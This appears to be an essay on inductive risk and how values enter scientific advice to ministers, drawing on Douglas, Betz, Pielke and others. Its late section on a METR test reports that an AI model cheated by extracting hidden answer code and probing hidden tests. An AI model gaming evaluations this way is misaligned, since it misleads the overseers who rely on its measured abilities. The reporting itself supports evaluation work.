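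| How the costs compare | Threshold | The adviser who puts the probability at 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm and a missed danger are equally bad (F = M) | 1/2, or 50 per cent | asserts the claim |
| A missed danger is nine times worse (M = 9F) | 1/10, or 10 per cent | asserts the claim |
| A false alarm is nineteen times worse (F = 19M) | 19/20, or 95 per cent | does not assert it |

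Two entomologists who agree about the evidence can therefore make opposite statements to the minister. The rule can also be used to infer an adviser's weighting of the two errors from what she says. A threshold of 70 per cent corresponds to a false alarm that is two and a third times as bad as a missed danger. An adviser who is 70 per cent sure that pesticides are killing the bees, and says that they are, is acting as though a false alarm were less bad than that, whether or not she has thought about it.

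When regulators judge whether a new drug works and is safe, F is the cost of releasing a bad drug and M is the cost of holding back a good one. Douglas argues that regulators can reasonably accept weaker evidence when the disease is usually fatal and has no treatment, and should ask for more when it is mild or doctors can already treat it.

The 95 per cent in the table is different from the 5 per cent significance level that many scientists use. In a significance test, a researcher calculates how often results at least this striking would turn up if the chemical did nothing. That doesn't give her the probability that the chemical is harmful, which also depends on what else she knows.

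The rule also leaves out the fact that the adviser can often wait for more evidence, and that waiting does its own harm if the bees keep dying. A more awkward complication is that F and M depend on what the listener will do. A false alarm does little harm if the minister ignores it and a lot if he bans every pesticide in the country. Douglas says scientists should consider the contexts in which people will probably use their claims. An adviser who took this to its limit would say "established" to a cautious minister and "not established" to a rash one, on the same evidence. That looks a lot like managing the minister, but the argument from inductive risk alone doesn't rule it out.

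### Three judgements in the dioxin studies

Hempel considered only the moment when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas's main addition is that scientists run the same kind of risk earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her examples come from experiments in which toxicologists gave rats dioxin for two years, then dissected them to look for cancer. Regulators used the results to set limits for people.

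Some rats develop tumours without any dioxin, so toxicologists have to choose a significance level, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals counts as an effect. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more missed effects. To see how steep this trade-off can be, suppose that one undosed rat in ten develops a liver tumour, that a harmful chemical would double this rate, and that the toxicologist has 50 dosed rats.

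| Tumours she requires before reporting an effect | Chance of a false alarm if the chemical is harmless | Chance of missing the effect if the chemical doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 5.8 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 10 or more | 2.5 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 11 or more | 0.9 per cent | 58 per cent |

At the usual 5 per cent level she would require ten tumours, and at the 1 per cent level eleven. Using more rats would reduce the chances of both errors. With 100 dosed rats and a requirement of 17 tumours, the two chances would fall to about 2 and 19 per cent. But Douglas reports that a two-year study with 200 rats, in three dosed groups and a control group, cost about $3 million.

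False alarms lead to regulation that is stricter than the facts warrant, which costs industry money, while missed effects lead to regulation that is too weak, which harms public health. The error from a missed effect can be large, because toxicologists usually space their doses about a factor of ten apart. If they overlook an effect at one dose and declare that dose safe, the "safe" dose is at least ten times too high. Most researchers follow their field's convention for the significance level. Douglas argues only that anyone who chose a level deliberately would have to compare these harms, not that the convention works badly.

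In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term cancer study of dioxin, which became central to its regulation. The most important results came from slides of the female rats' livers. Robert Squire re-examined the slides for the EPA in 1980, and in 1990 a contractor working for the paper industry had a panel of seven pathologists examine them again. The counts below, of livers with benign or malignant tumours, therefore all come from the same rats.

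| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

By 1990 pathologists had a new system for classifying liver abnormalities, which was supposed to make such readings clearer. The seven pathologists still disagreed, so they voted and called a majority of four a consensus.

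In all three readings, the two higher doses caused tumours, but the number of tumours differed. At 10 nanograms, the tumour rate exceeded the rate in undosed rats by about 30 percentage points in the 1978 reading, 35 in 1980 and 16 in 1990. The difference affected policy, because Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 reading.

A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will rarely raise a false alarm but will probably miss some cancers, making the chemical look safer than it is. One who calls them all cancerous will make the opposite mistake. The usual remedy is not to tell the pathologist which rats received the chemical, so that any bias affects both groups equally and the difference between them stays roughly the same. Douglas supports this blinding but explains that it could not work fully here, because the two higher doses caused visible liver damage. An experienced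 pathologist could recognise those slides, which included most of the borderline cases.

None of this shows that anyone's values changed the counts. The 1990 panel used different categories from its predecessors, and pathologists with no opinion about the paper industry might have voted the same way. Douglas's claim is about what the pathologists should have considered, and it requires only that some slides were ambiguous and that the pathologists could foresee the consequences of leaning either way.

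**The dose-response model.** Regulators also want to know what happens at doses far lower than the ones the rats received. On one view, every poison has a threshold below which it has no effect. Toxicologists sum this up in the maxim that the dose makes the poison. The other view comes from research on radiation, where a single hit can produce the mutant cell that starts a tumour. On this view no dose is safe, and a lower dose only makes cancer less likely. US agencies apply this view to chemicals that damage DNA, and accept a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Dioxin falls between the two views, because it seems to promote the growth of cells that are already mutant without causing the mutations.

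Rats given 1 nanogram had no more tumours than undosed rats, which suggests a threshold below which the substance is harmless, but the experiment did not settle the matter. If that dose gave a tumour to one additional rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would contain one such rat in every two experiments on average, and nobody would notice. The same effect in a million people would cause 10,000 cancers.

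Supporters of a threshold point to liver damage in the 1990 reading. Eight of the nine livers with tumours at 10 nanograms showed acute damage, as did all 18 at 100 nanograms, while livers at the lowest dose showed none. Supporters suggest that dioxin may have injured the liver, and that the rapid cell growth that repaired it led to the cancers. Because such injury has a threshold, the cancers would have one too. Opponents reply that the damage may accompany the tumours without causing them, since dioxin also promotes tumours in other organs.

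Countries that assumed dioxin is harmless below some threshold dose set their limits about a hundred times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. If the threshold model is wrong, the public lacks protection, and if the other model is wrong, industry pays for precautions that help nobody. Douglas concludes that scientists should compare the consequences of these errors before they adopt either model.

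A minister who receives a single recommended limit sees none of these judgements, which also accumulate. Suppose that, out of concern for public health, a pathologist calls doubtful slides cancerous, a statistician picks a lenient significance level, a modeller assumes that no dose is safe, and the minister then adds a margin of safety. Each choice is reasonable, but the limit now includes the same caution four times. An adviser who passes on the limit therefore needs to know how the people before her resolved their doubts.

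### Direct and indirect roles

Douglas distinguishes two roles that values can play in science. In the direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when a researcher studies bees because she cares about them. In the indirect role, a value only helps her decide whether the evidence is enough. Douglas accepts both roles when scientists choose a topic or a method, or decide how to use their results. She allows only the indirect role when they describe data or judge a claim, so a scientist cannot conclude that pesticides kill bees just because she loves bees.

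Her reason is that wanting a claim to be true adds nothing to the evidence for it, which is the part of the value-free ideal she accepts. Giving a value the direct role would be wishful thinking, because the value would take the place of evidence. Wishful thinkers also deprive everyone else of what they want from science, the chance to learn that the world is not as they hoped.

A value in the indirect role affects the threshold, F / (F + M), whereas a value in the direct role would affect the probability itself, p. As long as both mistakes do some harm, the threshold is below 100 per cent, and strong enough evidence will cross it. But if a scientist alters p to suit her wishes, evidence can no longer change her conclusion.

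Douglas gives the example of a study that seems to show different mathematical abilities in men and women. A scientist who believes in equality may say that a mistake would do great harm and ask for stronger evidence before she accepts the finding. Others can then ask her what evidence would be enough. Her dislike of the finding is not a valid reason to reject it.

The rat liver example complicates the separation between values and evidence. When a pathologist leans towards cancer on a doubtful slide, her values play only the indirect role in her own decision. But someone else then uses her count as evidence, which raises the probability p that this person assigns to harm. The separation holds within a single decision but not across a chain of them, which is a further reason to record how each person in the chain handled doubtful cases.

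Some philosophers think the ban on the direct role is too strict. In a commentary published with the lectures, Matthew Brown argues that well-tested values can count as evidence. Feminist values have helped researchers find flaws in many earlier studies, so he would infer from those values that a new study reporting a gap in mathematical ability is probably flawed. He may be right about the study, but the evidence in his example is that similar studies have often turned out to be flawed, which should make an anti-feminist suspicious too. Brown still considers Douglas's rule the best account available.

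*Towards A Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* starts from a different objection, that careful ethical argument has its own discipline and is more than a wish. It also discusses hypotheses that mix fact and value. "This dose is safe" would be an example, because it combines an estimate of the risk with the judgement that people should accept it. Philosophers may well need a theory of such claims, but an adviser can usually separate the fact from the value by giving the minister the estimated risk and then saying what level the adviser counted as acceptable.

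### Elliott's objection

The philosopher Kevin Elliott accepts much of Douglas's attack on the value-free ideal but doubts the rule she puts in its place. In *Douglas on Values* (2013), he argues that her distinction between direct and indirect roles for values can be read in two ways, each with weaknesses. It could be about logic, separating values that serve as reasons for a claim from values that help decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Or it could be about consequences, so that a scientist may consider the unintended results of a mistake but not the results she is aiming for.

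The trouble with the logical reading is that nobody can see how a scientist reasons, and she may not know herself. A toxicologist who works for a manufacturer and says the evidence is not yet sufficient could be honestly applying a high threshold, or he could have decided in advance that the product is harmless. An earlier paper, Elliott (2010), *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, concluded that the distinction between these roles might contribute to an ideal for scientists but would do little to regulate them.

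The reading in terms of consequences also fails to separate the two roles in the rat liver case. Suppose a pathologist calls a doubtful slide cancerous, knowing that this will favour stricter limits. Her concern for health played the forbidden role if she wanted stricter limits, and the permitted one if she was guarding against the harm from a missed cancer. Yet the concern and the resulting count are the same either way.

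Douglas replies that the distinction is about logic, and that consequences come in only when a scientist weighs the two possible errors. She concedes that outsiders cannot read minds, but says they can watch how an expert responds to new evidence. If the expert's values play the indirect role, evidence that reduces the uncertainty should eventually change his claims. If his claims never change, either his values are extreme or he is treating them as evidence, and in both cases a minister has good grounds to stop relying on him. Douglas adds that she also means scientists to apply the distinction to themselves.

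This is a good reply, but the test takes years and the minister has only until spring. An expert with a threshold of 95 per cent will also look immovable while the probability rises from 70 to 90 per cent, even though he is following the rule exactly. The minister can shorten the test by asking the expert now what result would change his mind. An honest expert should be able to describe a study that someone could carry out, while one protecting the manufacturer may ask for a study that nobody could.

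The distinction also allows bad values to influence science, provided they stay in the indirect role. A company scientist who cares a great deal about profits and very little about bees can set F at nineteen times M, demand 95 per cent, and never engage in wishful thinking. Hicks (2014) examines two cases in which values influenced science, argues that the distinction does not adequately explain either, and calls for philosophers to draw more on ethics when they separate legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. Douglas agrees that her rule is only a minimum. In the lectures she says that scientists also need the right values and that, since people disagree about what those are, the communities and institutions around scientists must share the responsibility.

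Elliott proposes that scientists state their goals and values openly. If speed matters more than accuracy in a particular assessment, they may use the faster test, provided they say so. Douglas worries that this could let a value count as a reason to accept a claim. But she and Elliott have similar views on what an adviser should tell the minister.

### Answering to experts and to citizens

Douglas thinks that advisers should answer to other experts for the accuracy of their claims and to citizens for their value judgements, and must be able to explain both. She borrows from the philosopher Julia Annas the ancient Greek idea that a real expert, unlike someone with a mere knack, can "give an account" of what she does. In the bee case, the adviser would explain how the pesticide kills insects, why she thinks disease is a less likely cause, and where a colleague might disagree. She would also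 explain why 70 per cent was enough for her, perhaps because she considers losing the bees much worse than a season of poor harvests. This would let colleagues challenge her biology and farmers challenge how she weighed the bees against the harvests.

Other experts must also check whether an adviser's methods match the values she says she holds, because only they can tell. Douglas admits that they are not always willing to do this. After the L'Aquila earthquake, experts abroad defended their colleagues when, in her view, they should have asked why nobody had corrected a false statement about the risk.

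How an adviser is accountable to citizens depends on how she gives advice. A committee that publishes a report can include people with different values and print their disagreements. A private adviser is accountable to citizens through the politician who chose her. Douglas thinks an emergency committee needs an even wider mix of disciplines and values. She also wants governments to use several kinds of advice at once, so that experts can check one another. If a committee's report stays secret, a politician can claim it supports whatever he likes. Douglas says President Nixon did this in 1969 with his advisers' report on supersonic passenger aircraft.

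Douglas thinks simpler arrangements don't work as well. Results are a poor test of advice, and if citizens elected their advisers, campaigning would take experts away from their research. Each new problem also calls for different expertise.

In his commentary on the lectures, Torsten Wilholt doubts that advisers in Douglas's system answer to citizens. A committee member may share the values of some group of voters, but they did not choose her and cannot remove her. A private adviser usually has a career elsewhere and loses far less than the politician when the government falls.

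Even so, Wilholt doesn't want to give citizens more control, because any power to punish an adviser for her values would also let them punish her for her findings. He points to the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. Residents asked the engineer Marc Edwards for help, and he played a key part in showing that their tap water contained dangerous amounts of lead. After the city changed its supply, many people believed the water was still not improving, but Edwards could not confirm this. Many residents turned away from him, and some began to listen to a Hollywood actor and a businessman with a new sponge for testing water.

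Wilholt's criticism is convincing, and it means that "accountable" overstates what Douglas's arrangements provide. Citizens get an explanation from the adviser and can vote out a minister who relied on her. A beekeeper who thinks the adviser set her threshold too high can say so in public, but only if she has disclosed it.

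## Whether advisers can report uncertainty and leave value judgements to ministers

An adviser who discloses her threshold lets farmers and beekeepers dispute it. She could instead avoid applying one by telling the minister that there is a 70 per cent chance that pesticides are a main cause of the bee deaths, and leaving the minister to judge whether that is enough to act on. In this approach, called deferral, the adviser reports probabilities or conditional results and the decision-maker makes the value judgement. If advisers could always defer, they would not need to weigh the consequences of error, and Douglas's argument would apply only to those who chose to give yes-or-no answers.

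### Probabilities instead of verdicts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out the case for deferral in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), a reply to Rudner. He agreed that nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be, so he concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and say only how probable they are.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give a 99.9 per cent probability that the whole batch is free of live virus. A doctor wants to use the vaccine on children, and a vet wants to use it on pet monkeys. If the doctor thinks that infecting a child would be 9,999 times as bad as protecting one would be good, then by the threshold rule in the previous section she needs a probability above 99.99 per cent. If the vet thinks that infecting a monkey would be only 99 times as bad as protecting one would be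 good, he needs one above 99 per cent. A scientist who declares the batch safe gives the doctor the wrong answer, and one who refuses to declare it safe gives the vet the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is wrong for everyone with less at stake. But if the scientist tells them both that the probability is 99.9 per cent, each can make the right decision.

The same reasoning applies to the bees, because farmers, beekeepers and the manufacturer will all act on what the adviser says. Deferral also means she gives a cautious minister and a rash one the same figure, 70 per cent, when she might otherwise tell the first "established" and the second "not established".

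Jeffrey did not think he had a fully satisfactory theory. It required an agreed method for working out how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, which would be hard to apply in practice. It also looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them. He accepted that these difficulties might be fatal to his proposal, but said that they did not make Rudner's any more defensible. As Harvard and Winsberg (2022) point out in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, Jeffrey left open whether the value-free ideal could be defended, although later philosophers sometimes credit him with defending it successfully.

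### Hedging until doubt no longer matters

Many advisers cannot honestly give a probability, but the philosopher Gregor Betz (*In defence of the value free ideal*, 2013) thinks they can still avoid value judgements. He grants that a scientist who must say either "dioxin causes cancer" or "it does not" has to decide how much risk of error to accept. But she can instead report every reasonable reading of the data and the results of several models, and show how the answer changes with the significance level. In the dioxin case, she would give regulators all three counts of the rat tumours and both models of what happens at low doses.

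A statement passes Betz's test if it is as secure as the facts that ministers already take for granted, such as that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. Scientists should weaken a claim that fails until it passes. For example, "The pesticides are killing the bees" fails, but "The deaths are consistent with pesticide poisoning, and we cannot rule out disease" passes. The weaker claim could still be wrong, but only in the sense that we could be wrong that coal burns.

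His model is the IPCC's 2010 guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge and sets out how to word a statement for each. Here is how it would apply to the bees, with invented figures.

| What scientists know | What the adviser could say |
|---|---|
| They understand the process poorly | We do not know why the bees are dying |
| The direction of an effect, but not its size | The pesticides increase the deaths, but we cannot say by how much |
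| An order of magnitude | They kill tens of thousands of colonies a year, not thousands |
| A range | They kill between 20,000 and 60,000 colonies a year |
| A probability | There is a 70 per cent chance that they kill more than 20,000 colonies a year |
| A full probability distribution | A curve showing how probable each number of colonies is |

As Betz reads the guidance, experts who cannot agree on a probability should give a range without a probability, and those who cannot agree on a range should give an order of magnitude.

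Hedging can make an adviser's statement safer but less useful. Betz answers that even a bare possibility can matter to policy. A minister who hears that the country could lose most of its pollinators may decide to guard against the worst case. This is true, but many things are possible, and the minister will want to know which of them the adviser takes seriously. An adviser who privately thinks pesticides are the most likely cause, but says only that they are a possible one, withholds information the minister could use. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, objects to hedging on ethical grounds. He defends a principle against passing the buck, under which scientists ought to offer their scientific judgement, and argues from the debates on climate policy that the hedging defence violates it.

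An adviser deciding how far to hedge is therefore choosing between misleading the minister and leaving the minister uninformed. Betz avoids this choice by setting the standard for assertion at practical certainty. Douglas had already objected that rules of this kind treat false assertions as the only mistakes that matter. Her objection is weaker here, because a hedged statement at least mentions the danger, but it still applies to whatever the adviser believed and left out.

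Betz also discusses the objection that ministers may ignore advice with so many qualifications. He says the critics who raised it gave no detailed evidence, and that somebody should investigate whether it is true.

### Why elected people should set acceptable risk

The best reason for leaving value judgements to ministers is political. Betz argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, not a handful of experts. If an adviser's concern for bees leads her to require less evidence before declaring pesticides harmful, her concern has influenced the policy even though nobody voted for her. Roussos (2023) spells out this worry in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*. A minister's values count because voters chose the minister to represent them, but they didn't choose the scientists, whose values are unlikely to match the public's.

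A second democratic argument concerns trust. According to Roussos, the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois held that society pays for science to get information that can guide policy, and that it will allow the research and act on the results only if it trusts the scientists. Liam Kofi Bright (2018), in *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal*, adds that Du Bois wanted to ensure that the people best placed to use scientific information could do so.

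Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, takes up a demand by the philosophers Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt that critics of the value-free ideal first understand what people wanted it for. If it kept unelected experts from steering policy, critics must find another way to do that or explain why nobody should want it done. Douglas proposes that advisers explain their value judgements to citizens, but as Wilholt points out, citizens still could not remove the advisers.

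The democratic argument shows that advisers should leave value judgements to ministers where they can, but not that they always can. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or the means to find and report every uncertainty, but says the ideal is still worth approaching.

### The air-pollutant dispute

Pielke and Douglas disagreed directly over a case Douglas invented. In it, an air pollutant is correlated with deaths from respiratory disease, but nobody has shown that it causes them, and controlling it would be cheap. In her 2009 book, Douglas argues that a scientist who acknowledges the uncertainties may still tell the government that the evidence "sufficiently supports the claim" that the pollutant contributes to respiratory failure. She considers this "fully morally responsible".

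Pielke reviewed the book in *The Myth of Objective Scientists* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2011). He thought her advice reversed precaution, because the scientist first decides that an action is worth taking and then reads the evidence to support it. He also asked what the scientist should do if control were expensive and some people stood to lose by it, or if qualified experts disagreed. In his view, the scientist should say what the science does and does not show, and leave the rest to politics.

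The threshold rule helps to show where this complaint is right and where it is wrong. Suppose the evidence gives a 30 per cent probability that the pollutant contributes to the deaths, and that missing a real danger would be nineteen times as bad as controlling a harmless substance. The threshold is then 5 per cent, so the adviser asserts the claim. If control were so expensive that the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent and the adviser would stay silent on the same evidence.

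The probability is 30 per cent both times, so she has changed the standard without distorting the evidence. If a better study reduced the probability to 2 per cent, she would withdraw the claim even though control was still cheap, whereas someone who had started from the policy would keep making it. Douglas's indirect role for values, which lets them set the standard but not count as evidence, is therefore not a form of wishful thinking.

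This view is still open to Pielke's other charge, that her adviser mixes a political judgement into a scientific one. Whether the adviser may make the statement about respiratory failure depends partly on the price of filters, even though the statement seems to be about lungs. The adviser would tell a country with cheap filters that the evidence is sufficient and a country with expensive ones that it is not, although people breathe the same air in both. A minister who doesn't know this may also count the low price twice, because the adviser has already allowed for it by lowering her standard of evidence and the minister allows for it again when deciding what to do. The adviser also had to estimate the cost of control, which is a job for an engineer or an economist.

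Pielke proposes that ministers ask what is known about a pollutant's effects at various concentrations, rather than whether it is a threat to public health, which depends on how much risk a society will accept. Or they can list possible regulations and ask what each would achieve, and with how much uncertainty. Scientists may still recommend action on weak evidence, provided they say that they are doing so. He calls the aim "value-transparent science".

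Douglas has since asked advisers to explain why their evidence was enough, which brings her position close to Pielke's. Her adviser would say, "I consider the claim supported, though the probability is only 30 per cent, because control is cheap." Pielke's would say, "The probability is only 30 per cent, but control is cheap, so I would act." Both sentences contain the same information. Pielke's wording is better for a minister, because someone who disagrees about the costs can keep the probability and discard the rest. If somebody quotes Douglas's version without its explanation, the value judgement will look like a finding. Betz noticed that Douglas elsewhere recommends making results conditional on stated value assumptions, which is a form of deferral.

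Pielke's remedy is in tension with his own book, though, where he warned that in a divided dispute one side will use a plain factual answer against the other. The question "What happens at each concentration?" calls for such an answer. The remedy works better with his other suggestion, that the scientist estimate the results of several possible regulations, because the answer then doesn't support just one of them.

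### Is a probability free of values?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He replied that settling on a probability itself means accepting a hypothesis. An adviser who reports 70 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70 per cent, and she had to decide that her evidence for this figure was good enough.

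Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered the objection among the most serious. Whether his answer works depends on what a probability is. Harvard and Winsberg distinguish two views. On the first, each body of evidence gives a hypothesis a correct probability, so the figure a scientist reports can be wrong. On the second, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which she has rather than accepts. But Harvard and Winsberg add that telling a minister about this belief has consequences, and a scientist who foresees them may be tempted to adjust the figure.

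Hempel raised a related difficulty in 1981. A scientist must accept some statements as evidence before she can calculate a probability. To estimate the danger of dioxin, for example, scientists first needed a pathologist to decide how many livers had tumours. Pathologists could also attach a probability to each doubtful slide, but they rarely do.

Rudner is right that an adviser's values may influence which probability she reports, but this matters less than it seems. If she could defend either 65 or 70 per cent, her choice makes no difference to a minister who would act on anything above 50 per cent. It matters only when the minister's threshold lies between the two figures, whereas the choice between "established" and "not established" matters nearly every time. She can also report a range of 65 to 70 per cent. Leaving the value judgement to the minister therefore greatly reduces the adviser's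 influence without removing it.

An adviser may also report a figure quite different from the one her methods produced. In Shanghai in 2001, IPCC authors wrote "likely", meaning a chance of 66 to 90 per cent, because they did not fully trust models that implied a higher chance. Ministers could not have made that judgement themselves unless someone had first told them about it.

Official scales for reporting uncertainty make it harder for advisers to leave value judgements to ministers. Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion by pointing out that advisers must convert beliefs that are often vague or awkwardly shaped into their institution's categories. The IPCC's 2007 report, for example, used "likely" for a probability above 66 per cent and "very likely" for one above 90. If a climate scientist puts the probability somewhere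 between 85 and 95 per cent, "very likely" may overstate the danger, and "likely" may make governments complacent. To choose between them, she has to compare how bad each mistake would be. Stephen John, in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, similarly argues that the IPCC, Betz's favourite example, does not avoid having to "translate" claims.

A finer scale would help, as would letting authors write "85 to 95 per cent". But institutions adopt coarse scales so that hundreds of authors use words in the same way and ministers can remember what the words mean.

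### Choices too deep to hand over

Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown argued in 2017 that climate scientists cannot pass all their value-laden decisions to policymakers, because they make so many of them during the research, long before anyone writes a report. Harvard and Winsberg explain, for example, that computer modellers do not always want the most realistic value for each quantity. All climate models leak energy at the top of the atmosphere, so modellers choose values for cloud formation that compensate for the leak. Such a value is adequate for a purpose that somebody chose, rather than true or false. A team that cares most about temperature may adjust its model differently from one that cares most about rainfall, and other teams then build the results into their own models.

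Medical trials involve similar choices. A trial that compares a new arthritis drug with one older drug does not show how the new drug compares with a different older drug, so whoever chooses the comparison decides what doctors can learn from the trial.

Betz would answer that scientists should vary these choices and report how much the results change. This works when the choices are easy to vary. But ten independent choices with two options each produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a minister to use. Some choices also can't be changed afterwards, such as the number of doses a toxicologist gave the rats in a finished study.

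An adviser can still find out which few choices change the answer most, leave those to the minister, and say which others she settled herself. This is less than Betz hopes for, and it requires her to know the work well enough to tell which choices matter.

### Advisers do more than report

Philosophers arguing about deferral usually imagine an adviser who answers questions about what the world is like. Roussos thinks this picture, which he calls the neutral advisor ideal, is too narrow. He represents a decision as a table with options in the rows, possible states of the world in the columns and consequences in the cells. The philosophical debate has mostly been about the probabilities attached to the columns, but scientists help to fill in the whole table. They often raise the problem, suggest what a government could do about it, and work out which consequences to count.

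His example is a village at risk of flooding. Water scientists alert the government and describe the danger as a risk to the villagers and their houses. One solution is to divert the water onto land outside the village. If nobody involved thinks about farms, the comparison may leave out the harm to crops and livestock on that land, and the farmers would lose out even if every probability in the report were perfectly calibrated.

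In February 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the British emergency committee SAGE discussed restrictions on travel and movement and called them "draconian" in its minutes. According to Roussos, this judgement kept them out of early consideration. The scientists probably felt they were only predicting that the public would not put up with such measures, but epidemiologists had no special knowledge of what the public would tolerate. Whether a measure is acceptable in a democracy is also not a scientific question. From mid-March the government closed schools and then imposed a lockdown.

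Deferral would have been right here. SAGE could have said how much restrictions might slow the virus, admitted that it did not know whether people would comply, and left the question of liberty to ministers. But to do that, its members would have had to notice that they were making a value judgement, and Roussos thinks they probably made it subconsciously.

People's attitudes to risk also influence who becomes an adviser. Roussos notes that two scientists may agree on all the facts, but only the one who dislikes uncertainty more feels the need to sound the alarm and volunteer for committees. A minister could then hear honest probabilities from an unusually anxious group, or from an unusually calm one if anxious scientists have stayed away.

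### Three scores for one AI model

A recent test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit research group, shows what an organisation can and cannot hand to its readers. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the length is the time a person would need, not the time the model spends running. METR uses more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

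In June 2026 METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it put code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard setup, so its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts.

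| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not stated |

According to Transformer, the lowest figure is about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the rival company Anthropic, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

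METR could have followed its usual rule and published only the figure of 11.3 hours. Suppose a ministry had decided to require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week. An official who saw only the usual figure would not have required them, even though the other two ways of scoring put the model above the threshold. METR published all three figures, which would show the official that the result depended on how cheating was treated.

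The official can also choose a figure to suit the purpose. A company that wants to know how much work the model will do as instructed has good reason to count cheating as failure, while someone who protects computer networks may care more about what the model can achieve by any means. But the choice is only partly a value judgement. Stealing the answer to a programming task shows skill at breaking rules, but it doesn't show that the model could have written the program. Whether 270 hours describes any real ability is a technical question that the official would have to ask METR, which says the figure is far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

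METR also made choices that readers cannot change by picking among the three figures. It defined cheating and decided how to look for it. If it missed some cases, they counted as successes, and even the lowest figure is too high. It believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, but readers cannot recalculate the results with different wording. All the tasks involve software. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is little use to an official who worries about systems that must almost never fail.

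Reporting three figures can mislead, too. Leaving out the cheating to get 71 hours removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, yet readers may take that figure as a sensible middle estimate. Its interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. METR gave no probabilities for the three scoring rules because they are different ways of counting, not rival hypotheses about one quantity. People can also quote whichever figure suits them, such as 270 hours for an official who wants a strict policy or 11.3 hours for a company that wants a lenient one.

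METR said it considered none of the figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model's skill in software and research was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. It also said it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research or that the model had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

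These conclusions are acceptances in Rudner's sense. METR gave no probability for any of them and must have judged its evidence strong enough to accept them. An official deciding about safeguards would probably find them more useful than the three figures, since they answer the question the official has to settle. They would have been easier to weigh if METR had also said how sure it was and what result would have changed its mind. METR disclosed that it had relied on OpenAI for some of the evidence and that OpenAI had to approve the post. It says the review did not change its conclusions, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

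## The case for open advocacy and its effect on trust

An adviser who defers to the minister on the decision gives only a probability and perhaps a list of options. If the adviser also believes that the minister should suspend the pesticides this spring, defenders of open advocacy think she should say so, as long as she presents it as her recommendation and not as a finding.

### Why an expert might speak up

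Scientists are citizens, and if a beekeeper may urge the minister to impose a ban, it would be odd if an entomologist had less freedom to do so because she knows more about bees. In *An introduction to The Honest Broker Framework*, Pielke calls issue advocacy "fundamental to a healthy democracy", though he expects scientists to think about their responsibilities before they take it up. This argument establishes the entomologist's right to speak, but it doesn't show that the minister should give her recommendation more weight than the beekeeper's. Her expertise justifies giving more weight to her estimate of how many colonies a ban would save, but not to her opinion on whether colonies matter more than harvests.

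A second argument rests on what the adviser knows. Most people think that a passer-by who sees smoke coming from a neighbour's roof has to say something, because the neighbour may not have noticed and a warning takes little effort. Experts are often in the passer-by's position, since their work lets them see some dangers before anyone else. The seismologists at L'Aquila were in this position when they let a false reassurance stand, and so are people who work on AI models that the public has not yet seen. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes': Anthropic CEO's Push to 'Pace' AI Development*, he feared that its technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and said that many others in the industry shared his concern.

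An expert who sees a danger has a duty to report it, but not always a duty to recommend a remedy. Someone who says "A tornado is coming, go to the basement" does both, and nobody objects because everyone in the building wants to live. An entomologist can warn that the bees may not survive another season and leave the decision on a ban to the minister. She has more reason to recommend a remedy if time is short and the officials could not work out a response without her.

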